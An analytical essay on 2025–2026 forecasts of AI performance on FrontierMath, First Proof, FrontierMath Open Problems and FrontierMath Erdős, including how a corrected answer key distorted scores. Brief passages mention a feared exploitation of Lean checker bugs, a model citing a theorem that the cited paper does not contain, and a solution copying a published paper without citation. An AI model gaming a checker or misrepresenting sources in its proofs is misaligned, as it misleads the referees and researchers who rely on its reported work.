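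On Metaculus, 293 people made forecasts on a question about a more extreme outcome, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The question resolved No, and the best score was less than half the threshold. Metaculus also had a version of the survey's question, where the latest estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. They could revise their forecasts as new scores came in, so their accuracy is less impressive than it would have been in January.

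### The human baseline and Ho's forecast

During the year, Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematicians, from undergraduates to people with PhDs, to a competition at MIT to find out how well people would do on FrontierMath. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved five problems, or 22%. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved eight, or 35%.

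A problem counts towards the 35% if any of the eight teams solved it, while o4-mini had only one attempt. However, no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, so a well-chosen team could probably score higher than 19%. The time limit also hindered people. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem, whereas o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

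The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Epoch AI adjusted for this by weighting the results for each tier, which raised the average team to about 30% and the combined teams to about 52%. It concluded that the human baseline was probably between 30% and 50%. But the same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, and it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tier. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much as o4-mini's, the human range would be about 15% to 27%, which AI had passed by October.

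In May 2025, Ho used the baseline to forecast that AI would score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. Looking back, Ho thought that even 75% would not have been unreasonable. Only a quarter of the problems at launch were rated as research-level, so a model that could solve most of the rest might score close to 75%.

Ho blamed the miss on two mistakes, assuming that models master the tiers in order and reading too much into o3's announced score. In practice, a model can fail a graduate-level problem and get a research-level one right, sometimes by guessing the answer from an informal argument. The 75% figure also relied on the benchmark's early mix of problems. In the version used to settle the question, only 60% of the problems were below research level, so the same reasoning would have given 60%.

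Mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. After Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 67% on the new version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Ho's forecast was still too high, because the question was about the original benchmark, but it may have been a reasonable estimate of what the models could do on problems without mistakes.

### What repeated attempts showed

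A score from one run doesn't show whether a model fails the same problems every time or sometimes gets them right. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) investigated this by running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. The relevant measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

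pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The benchmark's pass@k is the average, over all the problems, of the chance that the model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose there are three problems, and a model solves the first 90% of the time, the second 10% of the time and the third never. Its expected score on a single run is 33%. With eight attempts, it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of solving the second, so pass@8 is 52%. Pass@32 is 66%, and more attempts can't raise the score above 67% because the model never solves the third problem.

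On FrontierMath, each doubling of the number of attempts added less to pass@k than the one before. Earlier research had suggested that pass@k might grow with the logarithm of k, so that each doubling would add the same number of points. If that continued, enough attempts would eventually solve every problem.

| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
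| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not tested |

GPT-5 gained 5.4 points from the first doubling of attempts but only 1.5 from the last. Epoch AI extrapolated this decline and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

That check could easily have missed problems that GPT-5 solves very rarely. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem on one attempt is 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten problems were like this, 1,000 attempts in total would fail to solve any of them about 38% of the time. The experiment rules out a large supply of problems that GPT-5 could solve in a modest number of attempts, but it can't show that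 the remaining ones are impossible for it.

Epoch AI then combined these runs with 95 others, from several models and companies. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. They mostly solved the same ones. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that with further runs of all these models, the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 70%.

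Some commenters cited figures that combined several models or attempts, which are easy to mistake for ordinary scores. One Manifold trader wrote that the combined models could already get "as high as 70%", and another pointed out that the actual total was 57% and that 70% was a guess at the upper limit. Neither figure could have settled the market, which didn't allow pass@k. A comment on the Metaculus question about 85% cited a recent "result of 49%" as a reason to expect a high score. This was probably ChatGPT Agent's result after 16 attempts, since its score on a single attempt was 27%.

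The study implied that scores could roughly double the following year without AI solving any new problems, because a model that reliably solved everything that some model had already solved once would score 57%. Epoch AI had separately projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026, and it thought the new results made this believable. It also proposed checking where any improvement came from. In the example with three problems, a new model could raise the score from 33% to 67% by always solving the first two, which would be a gain in reliability. It could also reach 67% by always solving the third and doing no better on the others, which would mean it had learned to do something new.

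The estimate of what was out of reach assumed that about 10% of the problems contained errors. The June 2026 correction showed that the real share was much higher, so some of the problems that looked too hard may have had wrong answers in the answer key. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on the original problems in 2026. That was about the score Ho had expected AI to reach at the end of 2025, and still below the 57% that earlier models had collectively solved.

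## Forecasts for 2026 and the correction of the benchmark

By the end of 2025 the best models could solve 40% of the original FrontierMath problems, so AI Digest asked its survey respondents to forecast 2026 scores on Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that Epoch AI had added in mid-2025. When Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, scores jumped at once, even for models that had not changed. Anyone scoring the forecasts now has to separate the forecasters' misjudgment of AI from the effect of errors in the benchmark.

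### How Epoch AI built Tier 4

Epoch AI finished the problem set at a two-day meeting of several dozen mathematicians in Berkeley in May 2025. The invitation, Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, asked for research-level problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". Each participant had to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in nearby fields to make it harder for then-current models. Judges for five areas of mathematics assessed the problems. Epoch AI offered a prize for the best problem, judged partly by how long the judges expected AI to take to solve it.

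Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań, based his problem on a result in an unpublished paper about eight years old. According to the commentary site Garry's List, he then "spiced it up", added stumbling blocks and tested the problem on OpenAI's o4-mini to make sure the model failed.

Epoch AI estimated that experts could need weeks to solve a Tier 4 problem. Participants told Research in Poland (2025) that no mathematician could solve all 50. That is believable because the problems come from many specialities, and few people know more than one or two well. A model could therefore beat every individual mathematician on Tier 4 while scoring far below 100%.

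Epoch AI published two of the problems and tested models on the other 48. According to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best model on the day Epoch announced the set was o4-mini, with three right answers (6.25%). At one point, traders in that market gave a 61% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be between 10% and 20%. The record at the start of 2026 was within that range, at 19%, set by Gemini 3 Pro.

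In January, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%. It solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI but only five of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so OpenAI's access can't explain the record. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38% and also did better on the problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint. This showed a weakness in the benchmark's design. Epoch AI allows web searches, so an author who wants to block every shortcut has to know the literature better than a model that can search it. GPT-5.4 also solved Naskręcki's problem in one of ten extra runs. By then models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once.

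### What forecasters expected

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copied the survey's question and its main rules, which limited repeated attempts and costs as in 2025. Traders gave these odds:

| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Odds on 23 February | Odds on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5% | 4% |
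| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

If the odds are spread evenly within each band, the median was about 64% in February and 68% in May, so traders expected January's record of 31% to roughly double. Their odds on a score of 90% or more were 4% in both months.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, published a forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a January post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The ECI combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number. The top model then scored 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, which continues that trend for one more year.

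An ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's base set, Tiers 1–3. Cotra expected the real score to be slightly lower, perhaps 80%, because progress tends to slow as a benchmark nears its maximum. Cotra gave no separate number for Tier 4 and accepted the score the index implied. Cotra had overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, and so had reason to be wary of high guesses.

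Traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* were also confident about Tiers 1–3. On 19 April they gave an 86% chance that the score would reach 80% during the year. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on those tiers, so they were forecasting very fast progress. None of these forecasters knew that much of the test's answer key was wrong.

### The audit

Small corrections had begun in January. Epoch AI found that its grading program had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong, so it regraded the earlier runs, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained a point. Epoch AI also fixed a mistake in the wording of a second Tier 4 problem and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10%, but only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

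One of the published problems also had a wording mistake, so it didn't ask what its author intended. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which Epoch AI now recognised as the right answer to the question as written. Human reviewers have trouble noticing such mistakes because they usually know what the author meant and read the question that way.

On 11 May, two days after the second set of odds in the table, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced a much larger review. Epoch AI had used AI to look for mistakes, and the AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores.

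It released the corrected benchmark, version 2, on 12 June. The final share of faulty problems was 42%, higher than the first estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers of corrected and removed problems, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
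|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The errors lowered the highest score anyone could reasonably get. If each error made the expected answer wrong for the question as written, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and about 62% on Tier 4. A model could do better only by guessing what the question's author had meant or by making the same mistake.

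Epoch AI pooled runs from different models in October 2025 and found that together they had solved the same share of Tiers 1–3, 57%. The match is partly luck, because the models must have missed some sound problems and got credit on some faulty ones. But the benchmark's errors probably explain much of the limit that Epoch AI thought it had found.

Relying on AI could have biased the audit. AI is probably better at noticing mistakes in problems it can solve, so errors could remain in the problems it can't. If so, the scores on version 2 are slightly too low. Reviewers could also have changed correct answers to match the models' answers, which would make the scores too high. Epoch AI's human review was a safeguard against this, but outsiders can't check it because nearly all the problems are secret.

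### How much of the rise came from the correction

Comparing one model's scores on both versions is the simplest way to measure the effect of the correction. GPT-5.2's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 40.7% to 67%. On Tier 4, the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, rose from about 35% to 72.5%, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026). That article, by the marketing agency Digital Applied, took the two figures from different reports.

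Some arithmetic suggests that the correction alone does not explain the rise in GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score. Its 35.4% on the original test means 17 right answers out of 48. Removing seven faulty problems, all of which GPT-5.5 had presumably got wrong, raises that to 17 out of 41, or 41%. If GPT-5.5 then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%, which is still just short of the reported score.

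GPT-5.5 probably didn't solve all 12, so some of the gain probably came from luck or from differences in how the two tests were set up. The margin of error on the second score is about seven points in each direction, or roughly three problems. The score of a Google system called AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%, which would require it to solve only eight of the 12 corrected problems. Its two scores aren't directly comparable either, because it had no computing limit in the first test.

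The best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 40.7% at the start of 2026, set by GPT-5.2, to 87% in June, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the corrected version. About 26 of those 46 points came from the correction, which raised GPT-5.2's own score by that amount. The other 20 are the difference between GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 on the same corrected test, so they came from better models.

The best score on Tier 4 rose 79 points, from 19% at the start of the year to 98% in September. GPT-5.5 was scored on both versions of the test, so its results can be used to separate the effect of better models from the effect of the change of test. Better models account for the 16 points between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the old version and the 25 points between GPT-5.5 and the September record on the new one. The change of test accounts for at most 37 points, slightly less than half of the rise.

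How much of the rise is attributed to the correction and how much to better models depends on which model is used to compare the two versions of the benchmark, since a strong model gains more from a correction than a weak one. A model that can't solve any of the corrected problems gains only from the removal of other problems. Gemini 3 Pro had nine right answers, so the removals alone would have raised its score from 19% to 22%. If it couldn't have solved many of the corrected problems, using it for the comparison would mean attributing much more of the rise to better models.

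Epoch AI found that the ranking of the models hardly changed. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, even though they greatly understated how much of the mathematics the models could do. Most of the forecasts, however, were about the absolute score, which the errors had distorted.

### Saturation

Fable 5 led both parts of the corrected benchmark in June, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The one-point difference in favor of Tier 4, the supposedly harder set, is not meaningful, because only 41 unpublished problems remain in that tier and each is worth 2.4 points.

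In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported these results on Tier 4:

| Model | Score | Approximate number solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Astra missed one problem. The last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved was also solved that month. Tier 4 was now saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the maximum for the benchmark to tell models apart. A better model could solve at most one more problem than Astra, and Astra's own score might change by one problem between runs.

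Astra's score is also evidence that the corrections were sound. The answers are so hard to guess that a match on 40 problems means the answer key is probably right for those 40, unless Astra had already seen it. Prior exposure can't explain the whole score, because Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the problems from OpenAI. Even if all seven removed problems were among those 20, Astra must have solved at least 12 of the remaining 13.

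Digital Applied's June article quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying that FrontierMath would "probably saturate within the next two years", and possibly faster. Tier 4 saturated about three months after the article's date. OpenAI's announcement included Burnham's comment on Astra: "end of one era, start of another."

### Scoring a forecast when the test has changed

In June, Fable 5 passed the range of 80% to 85% that Cotra had forecast for Tiers 1–3, about half a year early. If Epoch AI had never found the errors in the benchmark, 80% would probably have stayed out of reach and the forecast would have been far too high. Cotra and everyone else had started from a best score of about 41%, but the models of December 2025 could already score 67% on the corrected test. Cotra expected the best score to rise by about 40 points in a year. On the corrected test it rose by 20 points in half a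 year, with little room left above it.

The ECI, the index behind the forecast, is a fairer test because it doesn't rest on one benchmark. Epoch AI reports that Astra had the top ECI in mid-September, at 166. A straight line from 154 in January to 169 at the end of December passes through about 164 at that date, so AI was only slightly ahead of Cotra's forecast overall. Astra scored higher, at 170, on the mathematical version of the index. In an August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that mathematics was "clearly well ahead of my predictions", but this referred to particular tasks, such as the hardest problem at the IMO, and not to FrontierMath.

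Traders in Manifold's Tier 4 market were almost certainly too optimistic if AI is scored against the original answer key, but much too pessimistic if it is scored against the corrected one. Their median forecast in May was about 68%, which is more than a perfect mathematician would probably have scored on the faulty test. But they gave only a 4% chance to the band that contains Astra's score on the corrected test. On the yes-or-no question of whether AI would reach 90%, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

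Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 "with comparable difficulty", the question uses the new version. Eli Lifland, who makes the final decision, could in theory rule that version 2 is easier, but Epoch AI changed or removed fewer than half of the problems, and the rest are as hard as before. The rule on costs shouldn't be an obstacle either. Astra costs at most $50 per million tokens and Epoch AI's tests allow a million tokens per problem, so such a run costs at most $50 a problem, while an expert who needed weeks would cost thousands. Unless Lifland finds some other fault with the result, the market will resolve to the top band on 31 December, because a later model can't lower the record.

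Metaculus instead responded to the change by annulling the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had 143 forecasters and a deadline of September 2026. The Tier 4 forecasts will therefore not be scored. Forecasters seem to have predicted how many problems would be solved, because Metaculus describes the effect of news on the forecast as "more problems". A count out of 48 can't be compared directly with a count out of 41. Annulment is fair to people who could not have known about the errors, but it discards evidence about whether they underestimated AI.

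Another Manifold market asked whether AI would score over 80% on Tiers 1–3, but its rules don't make clear whether the corrected benchmark counts. Its creator ruled that only "the original FrontierMath benchmark" would count, even if Epoch AI later added tiers or problems. The creator evidently had additions in mind and did not mention corrections. If version 2 counts as the original benchmark, Fable 5's score of 87% settled the question in June. Otherwise, the market might still resolve No even if AI solved every problem in version 2.

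## Tests made of unpublished and unsolved problems

A perfect FrontierMath score would not settle most forecasts about research, because somebody already knows the answers to the benchmark's problems. A researcher has to find a proof, often without knowing whether one exists. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, but a pre-release version solved two of the 68 notable unsolved problems that Epoch AI tried it on.

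*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) writes the typical forecast of what AI will achieve as a template, with blanks for the tools, research tasks, fields, cost, human supervision, success rate and quality. News of a solved problem rarely includes these details, for reasons Terence Tao gave in a 2026 lecture cited in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

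Three tests launched in 2026 are meant to supply this information. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, while FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős use problems that nobody had solved.

### First Proof in February

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers. Lemmas are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one, and each of these had a proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians put their proofs online in encrypted form and gave people a week to attempt the problems before releasing the key. According to *First Proof*, models had become so good at searching the literature that only unpublished results could show whether a model had solved a problem or looked it up.

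Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that two of the proofs were not fully secret. A nearly identical proof of the ninth lemma already existed, and an archived copy of a team member's website contained a sketch of a proof of the first. The models still couldn't fill in the gaps in that sketch.

The number of lemmas AI solved depends on whose AI counts:

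| Who ran the AI | Lemmas apparently solved |
|---|---|
| The organisers, with public models | 2 |
| Outside groups, with public models and scaffolds | 1 more |
| OpenAI, with an internal model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, with its Aletheia agent | 6, one of them disputed |
| Everyone combined | up to 8, some only partially |

These figures come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The gap between the public and the company results could reflect better unreleased models, better scaffolds or human help. Google said nobody had intervened. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that people picked the best of a few attempts on some problems, and that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

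Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that he had expected "maybe two to three" clearly correct solutions from public models, and that ten would have been very surprising. Public models managed two or three, though Litt was recalling his expectation on the day the answers came out. He later told Scientific American that the performance was higher than expected. The two remarks are compatible, because the higher scores came from company systems that the public couldn't use.

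Other reactions were mixed. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem, was "somewhat disappointed", while Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were in shock. Neither gave a number, so their reactions cannot be scored as forecasts. The organisers were surprised mainly by how much effort the companies put in.

### Tighter rules in June and October

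The organisers had not graded the February answers or checked how much people had helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fixed both problems. They ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input. They accepted only systems that used public models, which excluded the internal models that had done best in February.

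| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI | participants | organisers | organisers |
| Time limit | one week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | informal discussion | 30 experts, one verdict per solution | 30 experts, separate scores for correctness, writing and citation |

In June, two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if it was "essentially flawless" or needed only minor revisions. Referees treated an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction. A correct solution passed even if it was badly written or referenced. One passing solution included parts of a published paper, copied almost line by line without citation, and a journal would probably have rejected it at once.

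Several of the systems were harnesses, First Proof's word for scaffolds that call one or more models many times and check the results. The table combines the June verdicts with the October results, which come from First Proof (2026) and *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

| System | June: passed | June: cost | October: correct | October: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
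| OpenAI's model alone | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | $117 | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) | $36 |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | $4,799 | – | – |
| Princeton's Momus | 1 | $1,014 | – | – |
| MerLean, an academic harness | – | – | 4 | – |
| Anthropic's Siege | – | – | 3 | – |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | – | – | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil produced no answer to one June problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved it, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven", and why the October press release says that ProofCouncil improved by two problems, not three.

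Together, the AI systems solved seven of the ten problems in the June batch and all ten in the October batch. Those totals are not the score of any one system. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Even with identical rules, ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. A model with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would solve at least two more in a second set of ten than in the first about a quarter of the time.

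The extra correct answers from harnesses were expensive. In October, Astra alone cost about $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil, which used Astra among other models, solved two more problems than Astra alone but cost another $1,852, or over $900 per extra problem. Another harness, MerLean, relied on Astra and a related OpenAI model but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone.

The October rules gave negative scores to wrong answers, so systems had a reason to leave a problem blank. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for writing. Forecasts that AI would produce correct proofs therefore did much better in October than forecasts that it would produce publishable papers.

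### What the referees found, and what the authors had predicted

In June, most of the mathematicians who contributed problems recorded beforehand how long they had worked on them, or how long a good student would need. These times did not predict well how AI would do.

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 |
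| Metric geometry | about two weeks, part-time | 0 |
| Von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |
| Stochastic equations | four to five weeks | 1 |
| Lattice theory | four to five months | 2, with one system giving no answer |

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, AI tended to do best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Richard Schwartz, who had spent about four years solving a famous question about paper Möbius bands, contributed a variant of it. Three systems solved the variant by translating his published proof. He had written beforehand that a correct solution unlike the original would be wildly impressive, and none of the systems produced one. But on the problem about stochastic equations, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

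The failures show why reading the proof matters. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved. Solutions often gave routine steps in meticulous detail but covered the hardest one with a phrase like "standard arguments".

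Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote one of the problems, also gave probabilities. They thought a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of guessing the right answer and constructing the map it called for, and a 40–50% chance of verifying that the map worked. None of the four systems passed, although referees thought an expert might turn one attempt into a proof with substantial effort. If each system had an independent 45% chance, all four would fail about 9% of the time. But three of them relied on the same OpenAI model, so their failures weren't independent, and the forecast may have been reasonable.

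The June scores probably understate the share of ordinary lemmas that AI can prove, because the final set contained only problems that public models had failed to solve. Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers had the authors try them on several of these models for up to 30 minutes each.

First Proof can use each set of problems only once, because it publishes the solutions after grading. In October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that Ansatz, a newer system from a UCLA-led group, had passed all ten of the June problems. The paper counts nine proofs that an AI verifier accepted and one partial result, and it distinguishes this from validation by experts. Several members of the group had worked on the UCLA harness that got five passes from the June referees. Ansatz may be much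 better, but its ten passes can't settle a forecast about First Proof, because no independent referee awarded them.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Every First Proof problem has a fairly short proof that somebody already knows. Epoch AI's pilot set of January 2026 instead had 14 unsolved problems, which mathematicians contributed from their own fields. Before AI had a chance to solve the problems, the contributors rated each one as "moderately interesting", a "solid result", a "major advance" or a "breakthrough". They also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried it, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. Their guesses at how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success ran from a few weeks to ten years, and many contributors said that their guesses might be no better than noise.

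A program checks the answers, so each problem must call for one that is hard to find but easy to test. One "major advance" would be a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists, but no known method can find it. A computer could quickly check any that an AI proposed. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number, which no program can test completely. For these, Epoch AI runs the proposed method on large numbers for which nobody has an answer. Success is strong evidence that the method works, but not proof.

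The checker can confirm that an object works, but it can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI aimed for problems that each contributor thought at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated, though uncertain contributors often said 50–80%. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the collection had 50 problems by September, and Epoch AI estimated that 10–40% of them were unsolvable, so even a perfect AI might solve only 30 to 45. In July, Epoch AI had removed two problems because their checkers might miss correct solutions.

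At the launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier versions of the problems with known answers. They showed little promise on the real problems, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. The first problem that AI solved was posed by the mathematician Will Brian. It had been open only since 2019, so it would not meet the ten-year minimum that Epoch AI now applies.

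Forecasters did fairly well at predicting how soon more solutions would follow. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked for Epoch AI's count as of 1 May 2026 and attracted 118 forecasters. They gave a 29.3% chance to two problems and 8.1% to more than two, leaving about 63% for one or fewer, which was the actual outcome. The result they were forecasting depended partly on Epoch AI's rules at the time, which excluded problems solved by people and AI together.

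Epoch AI also listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive. A person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might already have contained most of the solution, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a search. Listing these early makes it harder for sceptics to invent new objections after a success or for enthusiasts to dismiss the ones already listed.

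### FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems call for a proof rather than an object that a program can test. In January Epoch AI decided against using Lean, partly because it feared that models would exploit bugs. By September it was willing to rely on Lean for a second set of unsolved problems, with a checker designed to resist cheating. A model can submit either a proof or a disproof of each statement, so a false conjecture no longer makes the task impossible.

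Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 statements from the 652 problems still open there. He included only problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal, and estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Bloom had previously criticised using the whole list to measure AI, because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to be easy.

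Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It works offline, with a library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve any, and neither did Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1.

Even this low score depended on the price of computing. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the cost of the run using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so an attempt could actually cost more than $500. During the run, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but Epoch AI didn't count this result in the score. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 4%.

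Erdős called the third conjecture, from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is one example, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another, with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if n is large enough.

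With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems all failed. Some of those attempts may have contained the right idea, since a model gets no credit for an argument it can't write in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in May, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove background results from scratch.

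Epoch AI's announcement included no forecast of how quickly the score would rise. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 25% includes work done with budgets and methods other than the benchmark's, so it is not a benchmark score. A forecaster who predicted "20% by the end of the year" would need to specify whether outside solutions count.

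Some of the 68 statements are also related. Three concern whether 5, 6 or 7 colours are needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours, and answering that question would settle all three. Another seven are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and Bloom concedes that one new insight could conceivably solve them all.

### Which forecasts each test can settle

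| | First Proof | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | solved but unpublished | unsolved, ranked by specialists | unsolved, chosen by Bloom |
| Contamination | related proofs online; solutions public after grading | overlooked earlier results | solutions may enter later models' training data |
| Cost | reported since June, no limit | no fixed limit | $300 per problem in the official run |
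| Autonomy | organisers run the AI since June | Epoch AI assesses each solution | Epoch AI runs the AI for official scores |
| Judge | expert referees | a program for each problem | Lean |

Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems in October 2026, but the same model solved only two of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős. A forecast in January that AI would solve most research problems it was given by the end of the year, without human help, would have been right on the first test and far too optimistic on the second. Much of the difference comes from the problems. Each First Proof problem is known to have a proof of at most 12 pages, while mathematicians have failed for decades to solve many of the Erdős problems. FrontierMath Erdős also requires proofs to be written in Lean, which accounts for some of the gap.

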